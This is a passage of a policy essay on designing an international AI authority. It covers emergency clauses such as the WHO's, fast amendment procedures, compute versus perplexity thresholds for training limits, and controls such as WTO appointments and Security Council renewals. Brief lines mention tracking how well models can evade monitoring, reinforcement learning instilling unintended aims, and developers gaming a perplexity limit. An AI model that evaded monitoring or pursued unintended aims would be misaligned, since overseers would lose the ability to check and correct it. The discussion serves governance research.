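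The amendments took effect through the opt-out rule, under which silence counted as consent. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a letter of 19 September 2024, began a ten-month period in which states could reject the amendments or enter reservations. The period ended on 19 July 2025, and the amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected the shorter deadlines of 2022, so the old ones still applied to them. Their deadline to object was March 2026, and their date of entry into force was September 2026.

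Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven did so because their parliaments had to approve new obligations first, and they are expected to withdraw their rejections once the parliaments do. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, seem to have had political reasons. The faster ten-month deadline evidently left some parliaments too little time, so some governments rejected amendments they had no objection to.

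The rejections leave states with different rules. If the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency, a rejecting state can reply that it never accepted that category. An opt-out rule gets a change into force quickly, but here it also made the rules less uniform, and uniform rules matter a good deal for a disease that crosses borders.

### Could the WHO order a lockdown?

The United States announced on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, that it rejected the amendments. *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), a statement by the US Department of Health and Human Services and the State Department, asserts that the amendments would allow the WHO to impose "global lockdowns, travel restrictions, or any other measures" of its choosing.

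The text does not support this. Both the original and amended versions define temporary recommendations as "non-binding advice". Article 3 affirms the sovereign right of states to make their own health laws, and Article 43 allows them to depart from the WHO's advice. The new duties are modest, such as designating a national authority to coordinate a state's work under the regulations, and maintaining or increasing funding "subject to applicable law and available resources".

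The claim would have had more basis if it had been about an earlier draft. One 2022 proposal would have deleted the word "non-binding" from the definition, and another would have had states undertake to follow the WHO's recommendations. Negotiators dropped both. People who had read only the proposals had some reason for alarm, but by July 2025 the adopted text had been public for a year.

A weaker version of the American objection is sound. Advice can have consequences even when it is not legally binding, as the vaccine contracts of 2009 and the court cases over COVID-19 decrees showed. But governments signed those contracts and wrote those decrees themselves. The remedy is for governments to decide in advance what a declaration will trigger at home.

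The members dealt with the same fear in the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that the Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. It denies the WHO's Secretariat, including the Director-General, "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" national laws or policies. It also denies them any power to make governments take particular actions, such as to ban travel, mandate vaccination or "implement lockdowns". Naming specific acts rather than a category should help the clause last. But the clause applies only to the Pandemic Agreement, so readers of the regulations still have to work out from several articles whether the WHO has these powers. The members could have repeated the clause in the regulations without reducing the WHO's authority, since it had no such powers.

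### Withdrawal and the unfinished annex

President Donald Trump had ordered the United States to leave the WHO on 20 January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The WHO's constitution has no clause on leaving, but when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to withdraw on a year's notice. In its statement, HHS warned that the amendments to the regulations would become binding "regardless of the United States' withdrawal" if the government did not reject them. Leaving an organization may therefore not be enough to free a state from its rules.

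Withdrawal is a principal's most drastic form of control, but the United States' withdrawal left the Director-General's emergency powers unchanged and removed the WHO's largest contributor. Völkerrechtsblog reports that the organization has had to cut programmes, including some in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The United States also cancelled about 80 per cent of its development agency's global health awards, which ended the work of thousands of community health workers who used to spot outbreaks. As a result, American officials learned of the 2026 Ebola epidemic only after it had crossed a border.

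The Pandemic Agreement is not yet in force either, because states cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries where new diseases appear would quickly supply samples and genetic data, and in return would get a share of the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. The negotiators missed their first target, the Assembly of May 2026. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. By adopting the main text first, governments secured the agreement while the memory of COVID-19 was fresh, but they put off the question on which rich and poor countries disagreed most.

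### A checklist for emergency clauses

1. Trigger. Define the emergency in the founding text or in regulations that only the members can amend, and include severity as well as spread. Add a lower level of alert, so that the decision-maker has something to use between silence and a full emergency. Any contract or national law that depends on a declaration should refer to this definition, not to a term in staff guidance.

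2. Decider. Let one official declare an emergency within hours, after consulting the state concerned, but make the declaration lapse unless a separate committee confirms it within, say, seven days. In May 2026 the WHO's committee needed only two. The official should not choose the committee's members. It should also be possible for the committee, or a group of member states, to demand a decision, since the worst failure on the WHO's record was a declaration that came months late.

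3. Permitted measures. List them, and make clear for each whether it binds. If the body may only advise, add a prohibition that names the acts people fear most, as the Pandemic Agreement does. If it may give orders, the list should be short and closed, with no residual clause.

4. Expiry. Set an end date for the emergency itself as well as for the measures. Someone other than the official who declared it should decide on renewal, and after a fixed period, perhaps a year, only a vote of the members should be able to prolong it. The text should state that a new finding about the same event does not restart the clock. An emergency that really does last for a decade, as polio has, needs a permanent programme with an ordinary mandate.

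5. Review. Require an independent review within a year of every declaration, and of every serious event that did not lead to one. The Director-General appointed the committee that reviewed the response to H1N1. It was fairly critical all the same, but a drafter should not count on that.

6. Dissent on the record. Publish the committee members' names and financial interests when they are appointed, and their votes and reasons within days of each meeting. Assign one member to argue against the view that most of the others hold. This should apply equally when the committee advises against a declaration, because the officials who hesitated over Ebola in 2014 did so in private emails.

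## Allowing rules to change quickly without renegotiating the treaty

Even under the opt-out rule, the WHO's 2024 amendments took 475 days to come into force. That is quick for a treaty but probably too slow for a limit on the computation used to train AI, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. The founders of an AI authority would have to decide which of its rules can change without ratification, who may change them, and whether a change binds governments that object.

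### Amendments and protocols that need ratification

Most treaties change the way they began, through ratification. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, shows how long this takes even when most governments agree. In June 1990 its parties met in London and adopted an amendment that covered more chemicals and created a fund for poorer countries. The amendment needed twenty ratifications and took effect after 773 days, and only for the states that had ratified it.

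Under a framework convention, governments first agree on general aims and a duty to cooperate, then add protocols with specific obligations. The Montreal Protocol, which was added to a 1985 convention, entered into force 473 days after it was adopted. The Kyoto Protocol, added in 1997 to the UN's climate convention, took more than seven years. It needed ratification by industrial countries that produced 55 per cent of that group's emissions, so after the United States declined to ratify in 2001, it could not take effect without Russia.

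Governments that would reject any particular limit can still join a framework convention and take part in later talks. But each protocol needs its own negotiation and ratification, so this approach is better for starting cooperation than for keeping a numerical limit up to date.

### Treating silence as consent

Shipping rules used to change by ratification too. The main treaty on safety at sea, known as SOLAS, required two-thirds of its parties to accept each amendment expressly. Governments adopted several sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none ever took effect. The 1974 version introduced tacit acceptance for most of the technical rules:

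1. A committee of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, adopts the amendment by two-thirds of the treaty's parties present and voting.
2. Governments have two years to object, or a shorter period of at least one year if the committee chooses.
3. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up half of the world's tonnage.
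4. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party that has not objected.

The normal procedure therefore takes at least eighteen months. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used it to adopt a security code for ships and ports, which took effect 567 days after adoption.

Under the WHO's rule, a state that objects exempts only itself, whereas in shipping an amendment fails for everyone if enough states object. A lone objector in shipping gains little, because other governments can inspect its ships in their own ports and hold them to the new rule. An AI authority's members could achieve a similar effect by refusing to sell chips to developers that ignored a new limit.

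### A vote that binds every party

The Montreal Protocol also has a faster procedure, called adjustment, for chemicals already on its lists. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, provided this includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The change takes effect six months after the official notice and binds every party, including those that voted against it.

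At their London meeting in 1990, the parties also used this procedure to replace a planned 50 per cent cut in chlorofluorocarbons, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, with a complete phase-out by 2000. The change took effect after 251 days, about a third of the time taken by the amendment from the same meeting. In 1992 the parties brought the phase-out date for industrial countries forward to 1996.

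The parties have made their adjustments by consensus, without using the voting rule. The rule probably still helps, since a government that others can outvote has less to gain by holding out. States accepted this loss of control only over the size and timing of cuts in listed chemicals. Adding a chemical to the lists still requires an amendment that governments ratify.

### Delegated acts under the EU AI Act

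The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission update parts of the law through delegated acts, which are measures that supplement or amend a law using a power the law itself grants. Under the provision reproduced in the Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training such a model cost tens of millions of euros. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A developer may contest the presumption, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold on other grounds.

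Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. The procedure is as follows:

1. The Commission drafts the change and consults experts from the member states.
2. It adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments vote.
3. Each has three months to object and can extend the period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, and the Council needs a qualified majority.
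4. If neither objects, the act takes effect.

Parliament and the Council can reject the act but cannot rewrite it. They rarely object, though in 2019 the Council blocked a delegated act on wireless links between vehicles. Either can also revoke the Commission's power at any time. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either opposes the renewal.

The EU amended the AI Act with a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law postponed the duties for high-risk systems and added two bans, but the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that it rolled back nothing already in force. The rules on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, so the 10^25 presumption and the Commission's power to change it remained in force.

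The European Commission had published its proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on 19 November 2025, so the whole legislative process took 250 days. Including drafting time, a delegated act could take nearly as long if Parliament or the Council used the full six months. But the legislature was hurrying to change duties that were due to apply on 2 August, and the original Act had taken more than three years.

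Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements and better hardware as reasons to change the threshold, but does not make clear which way it should move. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a model needs fewer operations to reach the same ability. Better hardware makes operations cheaper, so more developers can afford to cross the threshold. That is a reason to raise it, because the Commission's stated aim is to single out the most advanced models. A drafter should decide whether a threshold marks a fixed level of danger or the current leaders, because the two call for opposite corrections.

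### How fast a fixed limit loosens

For a fixed level of danger, the effect of delay can be calculated. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of ability. They related a model's position on it to its training compute:

C = k log F + b

C is the model's ability, F is the number of FLOP used to train it, k is how much ability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k uses three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a family share the same training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given C therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

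After t years, a developer who stays under a fixed limit can therefore do what would have taken 6^t times as much compute when the limit took effect. The table applies this to the methods above, counting from the day governments or the Commission adopted each change. It leaves out drafting and negotiation, which often take longer than the period counted.

| Method | Who decides | Example | Time to take effect | Loosening of a fixed limit |
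|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratified amendment | Each state, for itself | Ozone, London 1990 | 773 days | 44 times |
| Protocol to a framework convention | States that choose to join | Montreal 1987; Kyoto 1997 | 473 days; 2,624 days | 10 times; about 390,000 times |
| Tacit acceptance | Two-thirds of a committee, unless enough states object | Ship security code, 2002 | 567 days | 16 times |
| Opt-out amendment | The assembly, except for states that reject it | WHO, 2024 | 475 days | 10 times |
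| Adjustment | All parties, by consensus or a qualified vote | Ozone, London 1990 | 251 days | 3.4 times |
| Delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | EU AI Act | 3 to 6 months | 1.6 to 2.4 times |

Some draft AI treaties would let a change to a threshold take effect after thirty days, during which the limit would loosen by a factor of about 1.2. If the threshold went unchanged for three years, the limit would loosen by a factor of 216.

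The estimate of a sixfold yearly rate is uncertain. The estimates from the three LLaMA families were factors of 5, 4 and 20 a year, and the full range ran from 1 to 50. At a factor of 4 a year, a limit would loosen by a factor of about 6 in 475 days, and at 20 a year it would loosen by a factor of 49. Over 30 days, it would loosen by factors of only 1.1 and 1.3. A fast procedure is therefore valuable partly because it makes an error in the estimate matter much less.

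The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant, that every developer has the improved methods, and that test scores track the abilities the limit is meant to contain. Ho and colleagues assume that the rate is the same for small and large training runs, and say they had too little data to test this. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes evidence against this assumption. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP and 28 times at 10^17. If other improvements also work best at large scale, a limit that keeps training runs small would loosen more slowly than the table suggests.

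But the pace may have risen since 2025. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the errors OpenAI's models make when predicting text have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs may explain part of this, so the figure does not directly measure efficiency gains.

Even a compute limit that nobody updates would slow development. By Ho and colleagues' figures, better algorithms alone add about 0.3 units of ability a year, while leading models, which also use more compute each year, gain 0.55. Freezing compute would therefore remove a little under half of the yearly gain.

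### Compute or perplexity?

Given this calculation, compute may not be the right thing to limit. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives new evidence that compute is a poor guide to ability. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to recent gains. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Outside estimates had usually been too high. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10^26, so it would not cover most of these models.

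backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws the consequence for treaties. Many proposed agreements rely on monitoring the largest clusters of chips, and smaller clusters that nobody monitors may soon be enough to train dangerous models. A reply points out that Kaplan's figure covers most of the models, so the strongest may have used more.

Compute still has practical advantages as a measure. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and an inspector can check the number of chips and their running time without seeing the model.

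OpenAI's leaders have proposed a different measure, perplexity. A language model first learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, in a stage called pretraining. If the model gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −log p. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

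Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most AI abilities come from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. In a passage reproduced in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki proposes that developers commit not to cross certain limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. A perplexity limit does not loosen as algorithms improve, because it still applies to a developer who reaches it with a sixth of the compute.

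Kaplan welcomes the publication of such data but raises three objections to using it as the basis for a limit:

- Perplexity misses the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.90, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of about 0.876 and scored only 137. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.
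- Developers can make the number worse without weakening the model.
- A limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models acquire aims their developers did not intend. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

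The first objection is the most serious, and OpenAI's own data support it. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. Pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026, so a limit on perplexity would probably slow development more now than it would have in 2024.

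Independent critics view the proposal more favorably than Kaplan does. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) conclude in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that it would do more good than harm, but they also describe ways to game it. In their extreme example, a capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity. They think competent auditors would notice the most blatant tricks, but that some changes, such as a new way of splitting text into tokens, would be hard to classify. They also warn that developers could build up an overhang of better methods that they are not yet allowed to use, so abilities could jump if the limit were lifted or a company broke it.

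Comparing different companies' models is a smaller problem. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token and would make them appear closer to any common limit. An auditor could correct for this by testing all the models on the same hidden text and measuring the loss per character.

Alongside perplexity, Kaplan would track how able a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Faisal also wants outside auditors working inside the companies. These measures are closer to what governments fear, but they require far more judgement than a count of operations does, so they would give an AI authority more discretion. They can also raise false alarms. When Ho and colleagues tested their scale on simulated data, it usually detected a sudden acceleration within two or three months,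 but it also reported one in 38 per cent of the simulations where there was none.

An authority will probably need different measures at different stages. It can use compute to decide which training runs to inspect, because compute is known first. It can then use perplexity as a warning sign during pretraining, and tests of the finished model to decide what the developer may do with it. The founding text should describe the danger and leave the measures to an annex that can change. Similarly, Article 51 of the EU AI Act defines models with systemic risk by their capabilities, and uses a FLOP threshold only to presume that a model has those capabilities.

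### Safeguards on fast change

Governments that let a body change its own numbers can limit how it does so. They might consider four safeguards.

The founders could fix a range, say 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, within which the authority could set the threshold. Everyone would know the worst case before joining. But with sixfold gains each year, the authority would go from the top of that range to the bottom in about fifteen months and then need an amendment. A limit on the rate of change, such as no more than a factor of ten in any twelve months, would last longer. The AI Act imposes neither a range nor a rate limit on the Commission.

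The treaty could let the authority **tighten limits but not loosen them**. This protects the limits against lobbying, and it suits cases where a limit that is too loose does more harm than one that is too strict. But a mistake would last until the members amended the treaty, and officials who cannot undo a decision may hesitate to make it. It would be better to let the authority reverse its own tightening but never loosen a limit beyond the level the members ratified. The treaty should also state that lowering a threshold counts as tightening, because "tightening" is ambiguous when a smaller number brings in more developers.

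A change could lapse automatically after a year unless the members confirm it. This works well for a temporary order, but a threshold that lapses reverts to an older figure. If efficiency has risen sixfold since that figure was set, it now permits six times as much as it did then, so the members would have loosened the limit simply by failing to agree.

The founders could instead include a schedule that lowers the threshold every year unless the members stop it, much as the Montreal Protocol set dates for successive cuts. To offset sixfold annual gains, a threshold of 10^25 would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^24 after one year and 4.6 × 10^22 after three. The latter is about a seventh of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, so the rule would cover many developers who pose no particular danger. A compute threshold can therefore probably remain the main test for only a few years, and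 the treaty should set a date by which members must renew or replace it.

**Published reasons.** The authority would publish its data, its estimate of efficiency and the arguments against the change. Outsiders could then check the estimate, which may be wrong by a factor of several, and a court would have a record to review. Some of the evidence would be commercially sensitive. Pachocki notes that publishing perplexity figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands. An independent auditor could see the confidential figures and publish an opinion on whether they support the decision.

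The authority should have to publish its reasons for each change, which takes little effort. Of the other safeguards, limits on how fast it can change a rule and how far it can loosen one seem the most useful, because they restrict the authority without making it wait for every government. Members could vote within six months to confirm or cancel each change. If they failed to agree, the stricter of the old and new figures would apply until a set date.

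### What should change only slowly

Existing systems set similar limits on what can be changed quickly. Tacit acceptance does not apply to the articles of the shipping treaty, which include the rules for amending it. The ozone treaty's parties can adjust the cuts in a listed chemical by vote, but cannot add a chemical that way. The EU treaties allow delegated acts to change only the "non-essential elements" of a law, and the law must define the delegation's objectives, content, scope and duration.

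Courts can enforce such a line. The Council had the power to update border surveillance rules through a fast procedure. In 2010 it used that power to adopt measures for guards at sea, including powers to stop ships, search them and take the people on board to another country. In 2012 the European Court of Justice annulled the measures because such powers affect fundamental rights and require a political choice by the legislature.

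For an AI authority, the founders should put the following out of reach of any fast procedure:

- its purpose, and the kinds of AI activity that it may regulate;
- the kinds of orders it may give and the penalties it may impose;
- the members' voting rules and their right to withdraw;
- the power of a court or other outside body to review its decisions;
- the fast procedure itself, including the limits on how far a number may move.

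The last item matters most because a body that can amend its own procedure can remove every other limit, much as the Philadelphia delegates replaced the ratification rule.

Changing a numerical threshold can also change the authority's scope. An authority whose threshold covers five companies is very different from one whose threshold covers five thousand, even if the purpose clause stays the same. The treaty could therefore require a full vote of the members for any new threshold that would more than double the number of developers covered.

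## Keeping control of a body without disabling it

A treaty can forbid a body to change certain rules, but somebody has to act when the body ignores the prohibition. Principals have eight main controls for this purpose. The members of an international organization seldom agree on using any of them, so a drafter should ask what each control does when the members disagree.

| Control | How members use it | If members disagree |
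|---|---|---|
| Appointments | They choose the body's judges or officials | The power stops gradually, as terms end and seats stay empty |
| Recall | They remove an official before the term ends | The power continues, and the official stays |
| Budget | They approve the money, usually every year or two | The power stops when the money runs out |
| Reporting | They require the body to account for its work | The power continues, and the report goes unanswered |
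| Veto | They refuse consent to a particular act | That act stops, and the rest of the work continues |
| Sunset clause | They renew a power by a set date | The power stops on that date |
| Override | They reverse a decision or correct an interpretation | The power continues, and the decision stands |
| Exit | A member leaves | The power continues over everyone except the leaver |

Drafters can change most of these defaults. If the EU has no budget by the start of the year, for example, it may spend each month up to a twelfth of the previous year's budget. A veto can also be designed so that disagreement lets a measure through, as with the European Commission's delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

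A control that makes a power lapse by default favours whoever is content to let it lapse. With the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN's monitoring of North Korea, that was a single government in each case.

### The United States and the WTO Appellate Body

The WTO, founded in 1995, settles trade disputes in two stages. A panel hears the case, and the loser may appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats. Its judges serve four-year terms, renewable once, and three of them hear each appeal.

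The WTO's founders made the Appellate Body's rulings hard to block but its appointments easy to block. South Centre's *Crisis at the WTO's Appellate Body* (2019) calls the adoption of rulings "quasi-automatic", because members could stop one only by a consensus that included the government that had won. Filling a seat also required consensus, so a single member could prevent an appointment.

WTO members could also override the Appellate Body by adopting a binding interpretation of the WTO agreements with a three-quarters majority. A similar power would have suited the European Court of Justice, but WTO members had never used theirs by the time the Appellate Body collapsed. They are used to deciding by consensus, and a government that has won a case has no reason to help reverse the ruling. Testimony to the Senate Finance Committee (2020) describes the result as a strong dispute system beside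 weak negotiations. A drafter who wants an override should therefore put it on a regular agenda, so that members get used to voting on it.

The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of some judges on the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, though members later filled the seats. From 2017, the Trump administration refused to agree to replacements as judges' terms ended. The US trade representative's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (USTR, 2020) sets out the American complaints. New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, had already led months of talks on these complaints, and his draft decision, in *Informal Process on Matters Related to the Functioning of the Appellate Body* (Walker, 2019), answered most of them.

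| American complaint | Existing rule | Walker's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Some appeals took more than a year | No appeal may exceed 90 days | 90 days, unless the parties agree to more |
| Judges went on deciding appeals after their terms ended | Only members appoint judges | No new cases in a judge's last 60 days; judges may finish a case already heard |
| Judges re-examined facts, including the meaning of national laws | Appeals cover only questions of law | The meaning of national law is a fact and not open to appeal |
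| Judges gave opinions on questions the dispute did not raise | The system exists to resolve disputes | No rulings on issues that neither party raised |
| Panels had to follow earlier rulings unless they had "cogent reasons" not to | Only members may adopt binding interpretations | Rulings create no precedent, but panels should consider relevant ones |
| Judges invented obligations, such as a ban on "zeroing" | Rulings may not add to members' obligations | Restates the rule, and the special standard for reviewing anti-dumping duties |

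Zeroing is a way of calculating how far a foreign company has underpriced its exports. It ignores the sales that were not underpriced, so it produces higher duties.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*, the Appellate Body's defenders cited its limited resources, vague treaty language and the flexibility that any interpreter of treaties needs. A harsher blog post, *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020), calls the US Trade Representative's report "sophomoric" and accuses the United States of wanting permission for protectionist measures that break the rules.

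The complaints about deadlines and expired terms are the strongest, because the text leaves little to interpret. The complaints about substance are harder to judge. USTR points out that other members had brought 155 disputes against the United States, and that by some counts about 90 per cent of those pursued ended in a finding against it. This rate does not show that the judges misread the treaty, because governments tend to sue when they expect to win.

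Walker noted that adopting his draft would amount to a shared assessment that the Appellate Body had not always worked as intended. In *EU Statement by Ambassador João Aguiar Machado at the General Council meeting*, the EU's ambassador, Aguiar Machado (2019), called the draft "sound and balanced". The United States rejected it. According to *WTO’s Appellate Body Reform*, from WITA, a Washington trade association, the Americans replied that the Appellate Body was already ignoring clear language.

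That was a fair objection, since the draft repeated rules without attaching any penalty for breaking them. But the United States could have asked for a penalty, such as having an appeal lapse after 90 days and leaving the panel's ruling in force. USTR instead said its purpose was to "examine and explain the problem, not dictate solutions".

That November the United States also held up the WTO's budget for the next two years while questioning the pay of judges whose terms had expired, according to WITA's *With the WTO Appellate Body Becoming Dysfunctional on December 11*. On 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three judges it needed to hear an appeal, and the last judge left a year later.

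### Appeals to an empty bench

WTO members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses before a panel can stop the case by appealing to the Appellate Body, whose seats are all empty. The WTO had counted 32 such appeals by April 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Appellate Body*.

On 24 February 2026 the United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time, and it also appealed to that body against a ruling for China on American clean-energy tax credits (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). Supporters of the Appellate Body do the same. The EU and Indonesia appealed against each other in November 2025 over steel duties, although the EU had repeatedly asked Indonesia to accept arbitration instead. Because the United States blocks appointments, any government can in effect veto a ruling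 in a case it loses.

Some WTO members set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement as a substitute for the Appellate Body. Its members promise one another to take appeals there, under an existing article of the WTO's dispute rules that lets parties agree to arbitration. The EU and Colombia used it in a dispute over frozen fries. *Barbados joins temporary mechanism designed to resolve trade disputes*, from Nation News, reports that Barbados was the 60th member to join. China, Japan and Brazil belong to it, while the United States, India and Indonesia do not. If either side in a dispute is outside the arrangement, the loser can still appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain inoperative for years and hope that the substitute will eventually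 cover every WTO member.

The blockade did not get rid of the rulings that the United States disliked. IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* finds that panels still treat the Appellate Body's case law as implicitly authoritative. No appeal judges remain to revise those rulings, and the members have not used their power to override them. A government that thinks a court has misread a treaty should be wary of closing it, because the court's readings may remain influential after it closes.

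On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the Appellate Body's seats, and the United States refused again. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that the American delegate recalled 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019 and would not let the body work while members discussed reform. The United States had earlier asked members to reflect on whether a reformed system was possible, according to USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026).

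One idea under discussion is to make panel reports final. That would end appeals to the Appellate Body, which has no members, but it would also leave panels' mistakes uncorrected. Governments still bring cases, filing 13 new disputes in 2025, up from 10 in 2024 (MLex, *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says*, 2026).

### Russia and the panel on North Korea

The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear weapons in 2006. In 2009 it added a panel of eight experts to investigate breaches and report twice a year. The sanctions have no end date, but the panel's mandate ran for a year at a time. Each renewal needed nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States).

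For fourteen years the Security Council unanimously renewed the mandate of the expert panel on North Korea sanctions. On 28 March 2024 thirteen members voted to renew it, China abstained and Russia vetoed the renewal. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* (2024), Russia's delegate said that the panel relied on newspaper headlines and poor photographs and served Western policy. He also objected that only North Korea faced sanctions without a time limit. Russia had proposed that the whole sanctions regime expire after a year unless the Council renewed it.

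The American delegate explained the veto more simply, saying the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations. The timing supports him, since the veto came weeks after the panel said it was investigating reports of arms transfers between North Korea and Russia (Bottollier-Depois, 2024, *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN's N.Korea sanctions*). South Korea's delegate compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed".

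Russia's complaint about open-ended sanctions deserves an answer, since other members could keep them in force for decades by refusing to lift them. But Russia's remedy only ended the panel's mandate, on 30 April 2024, and left the sanctions in place. Lifting them would have taken nine votes and the consent of the United States, Britain and France, whereas Russia could end the inspection of compliance with its vote alone. The Council had set an expiry date for the panel, but the sanctions needed regular review more.

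In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team. The team had published two reports by October 2025, but it lacks the authority of a Council body. North Korea calls it illegal and unconnected to the UN, according to Reuters' *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says* (2026). Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) shows that the Council's sanctions committee still had no chair for the year that month.

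If a monitoring body has a sunset clause, a majority should be able to renew its mandate, and no member should be able to veto the renewal. Better still, the monitoring could last exactly as long as the rules it checks. Members whose conduct the body is investigating should have no vote on its renewal, although they will dispute whether this exclusion applies to them.

### The removal of José Bustani

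The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects the destruction of chemical weapons. Its members appointed José Bustani, a Brazilian, as its first Director-General in 1997. In May 2000, a year before his term ended, they renewed it by acclamation until May 2005. In February 2002, a year before it invaded Iraq, the United States asked him to resign, accusing him of poor financial management, secrecy and damaging staff morale. Bustani has long maintained that the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq under the agency's inspections.

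The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, from the court that hears employment disputes at many international organizations, sets out what followed:

1. On 21 March 2002 the United States proposed a motion of no confidence in the agency's Executive Council. Seventeen members supported it, five opposed it and eighteen abstained. It needed two-thirds of all the Council's members, so it failed.
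2. The United States then called a special session of the conference of all member states.
3. On 22 April the conference dismissed Bustani with immediate effect, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions. Its rules count only votes for and against, so 48 was enough.

The abstentions decided both votes. They counted against removal in the Council but did not count in the conference, which dismissed him even though fewer than half of the delegations taking part voted to do so. Bustani also alleged that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. A large contributor can make such a threat alone, and other members may then vote to save the agency's budget, whatever they think of its head.

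The agency argued before the tribunal that the dismissal was a political decision and so no court could review it. The judges replied that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision, even when the organization's highest body does it for political reasons. They found the stated ground, a "lack of confidence", extremely vague. Fixed terms protect the independence of an organization's head, and if members could end them at will, officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". The tribunal did not rule out dismissal for grave misconduct, but the accused must be able to defend himself before an independent and impartial body, and Bustani was given no chance to do so.

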